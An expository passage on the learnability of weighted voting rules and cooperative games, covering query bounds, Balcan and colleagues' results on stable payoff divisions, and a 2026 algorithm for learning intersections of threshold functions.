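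With weights of 0 and 1, the learner can start with all the voters and try removing each one in turn, leaving out anyone the coalition can win without. This takes n questions and leaves a minimal winning coalition. The learner then tests each outsider by swapping them in for one member. The outsider has weight 1 if the new coalition wins and 0 if it loses. For 100 voters this takes at most 199 questions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 for the rules with negative weights.

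Consultants who help people make decisions face a similar task. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, studies rules that rate an option, such as a car, as good if it meets a sufficient set of criteria. The criteria act as voters, and a rule with weights and a threshold is a special case. Ersek Uyanık asks people to classify concrete options rather than state weights, because the same weight can mean different things in different models. If the rule is assumed only to be monotone, a method due to Hansel needs the fewest questions in the worst case. For six criteria, it takes at most 35 questions, although there are 64 possible sets of criteria.

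### Learning cooperative games

In a cooperative game, each coalition has a value, which need not be 0 or 1. Balcan and colleagues ask which classes of these games a learner can identify efficiently from random coalitions and their values. A learner can do this for weighted voting games and for "threshold task games", where a coalition earns the value of the best task whose threshold its total weight reaches. Their linear program for threshold task games requires non-negative weights. As printed, it adds a small tolerance to the next task's threshold instead of subtracting it, so a coalition could reach a threshold that it should fall below.

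Other classes of games differ in how easily they can be learned. In a network flow game, the players are the links of a network and a coalition's value is the amount that can flow through its links. These games are not efficiently learnable unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists think is false, but they are if every observed coalition is a single path. Games in which each pair of players adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to a coalition's value can be learned by solving linear equations.

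Balcan and colleagues also show how to divide a payoff without learning the game. A division is stable if every coalition receives at least its value, so that none would do better on its own. They find the division with the smallest total payment that meets this condition for the observed coalitions. With enough examples, this division is very likely to give all but a small fraction of future coalitions at least their value. Its total payment is no larger than that of any fully stable division. This holds for every cooperative game, including ones that are hard to learn.

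Here too, the program must explicitly require non-negative payments if it includes only a sample of coalitions. Balcan and colleagues' published program omits this condition, so if a player is in none of the observed coalitions, that player's payment can fall without limit. When the program includes every coalition, the single-player coalitions prevent this.

Later work has extended the idea. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) divides credit among cooperating AI agents from a sample of coalitions, and uses linear classifiers to prove that the division is probably stable. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) treats neurons in a language model as players that form groups. Following Sliwinski and Zick (2017), it requires only that a random coalition be unlikely to prefer breaking away. For elections with several winners, *A Linear Theory of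 Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) uses the Natarajan dimension, which generalizes the VC dimension to more than two outcomes, to measure how many examples a learner needs.

### Rules that combine several sets of weights

Many real rules, such as Canada's amending formula, require a coalition to win two weighted games at once. Balcan and colleagues point out that learning a rule that combines even two games is NP-hard if the learner must output a rule of the same form. When a proposal fails, the learner can't tell from the record which of the two conditions it failed.

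Requiring non-negative weights doesn't make this easier. Littlestone's method turns any two threshold functions of n voters into two voting games among 2n voters, where each original voter has a partner who always votes the opposite way. A fast learner for pairs of voting games would therefore also learn pairs of threshold functions quickly.

In 2026, Alman and colleagues found an algorithm that learns any combination of a fixed number of threshold functions under arbitrary distributions in time 2^(√n), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Until then, no known algorithm had an exponent growing more slowly than n, even for two threshold functions. The new algorithm doesn't contradict the NP-hardness result because it doesn't have to output a rule of the same form.

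For two functions, the algorithm picks a random direction and keeps only the examples that lie far along it. With probability about 2^(−√n), the direction is close enough to one function's weight vector that this function gives the same answer on nearly all the examples kept. If that answer is no, nearly all of these examples are labeled no, and if it is yes, the other function alone determines the labels and linear programming can learn it. Either way, the algorithm gets a rule slightly better than guessing. It repeats this many times and combines the results into an accurate rule.
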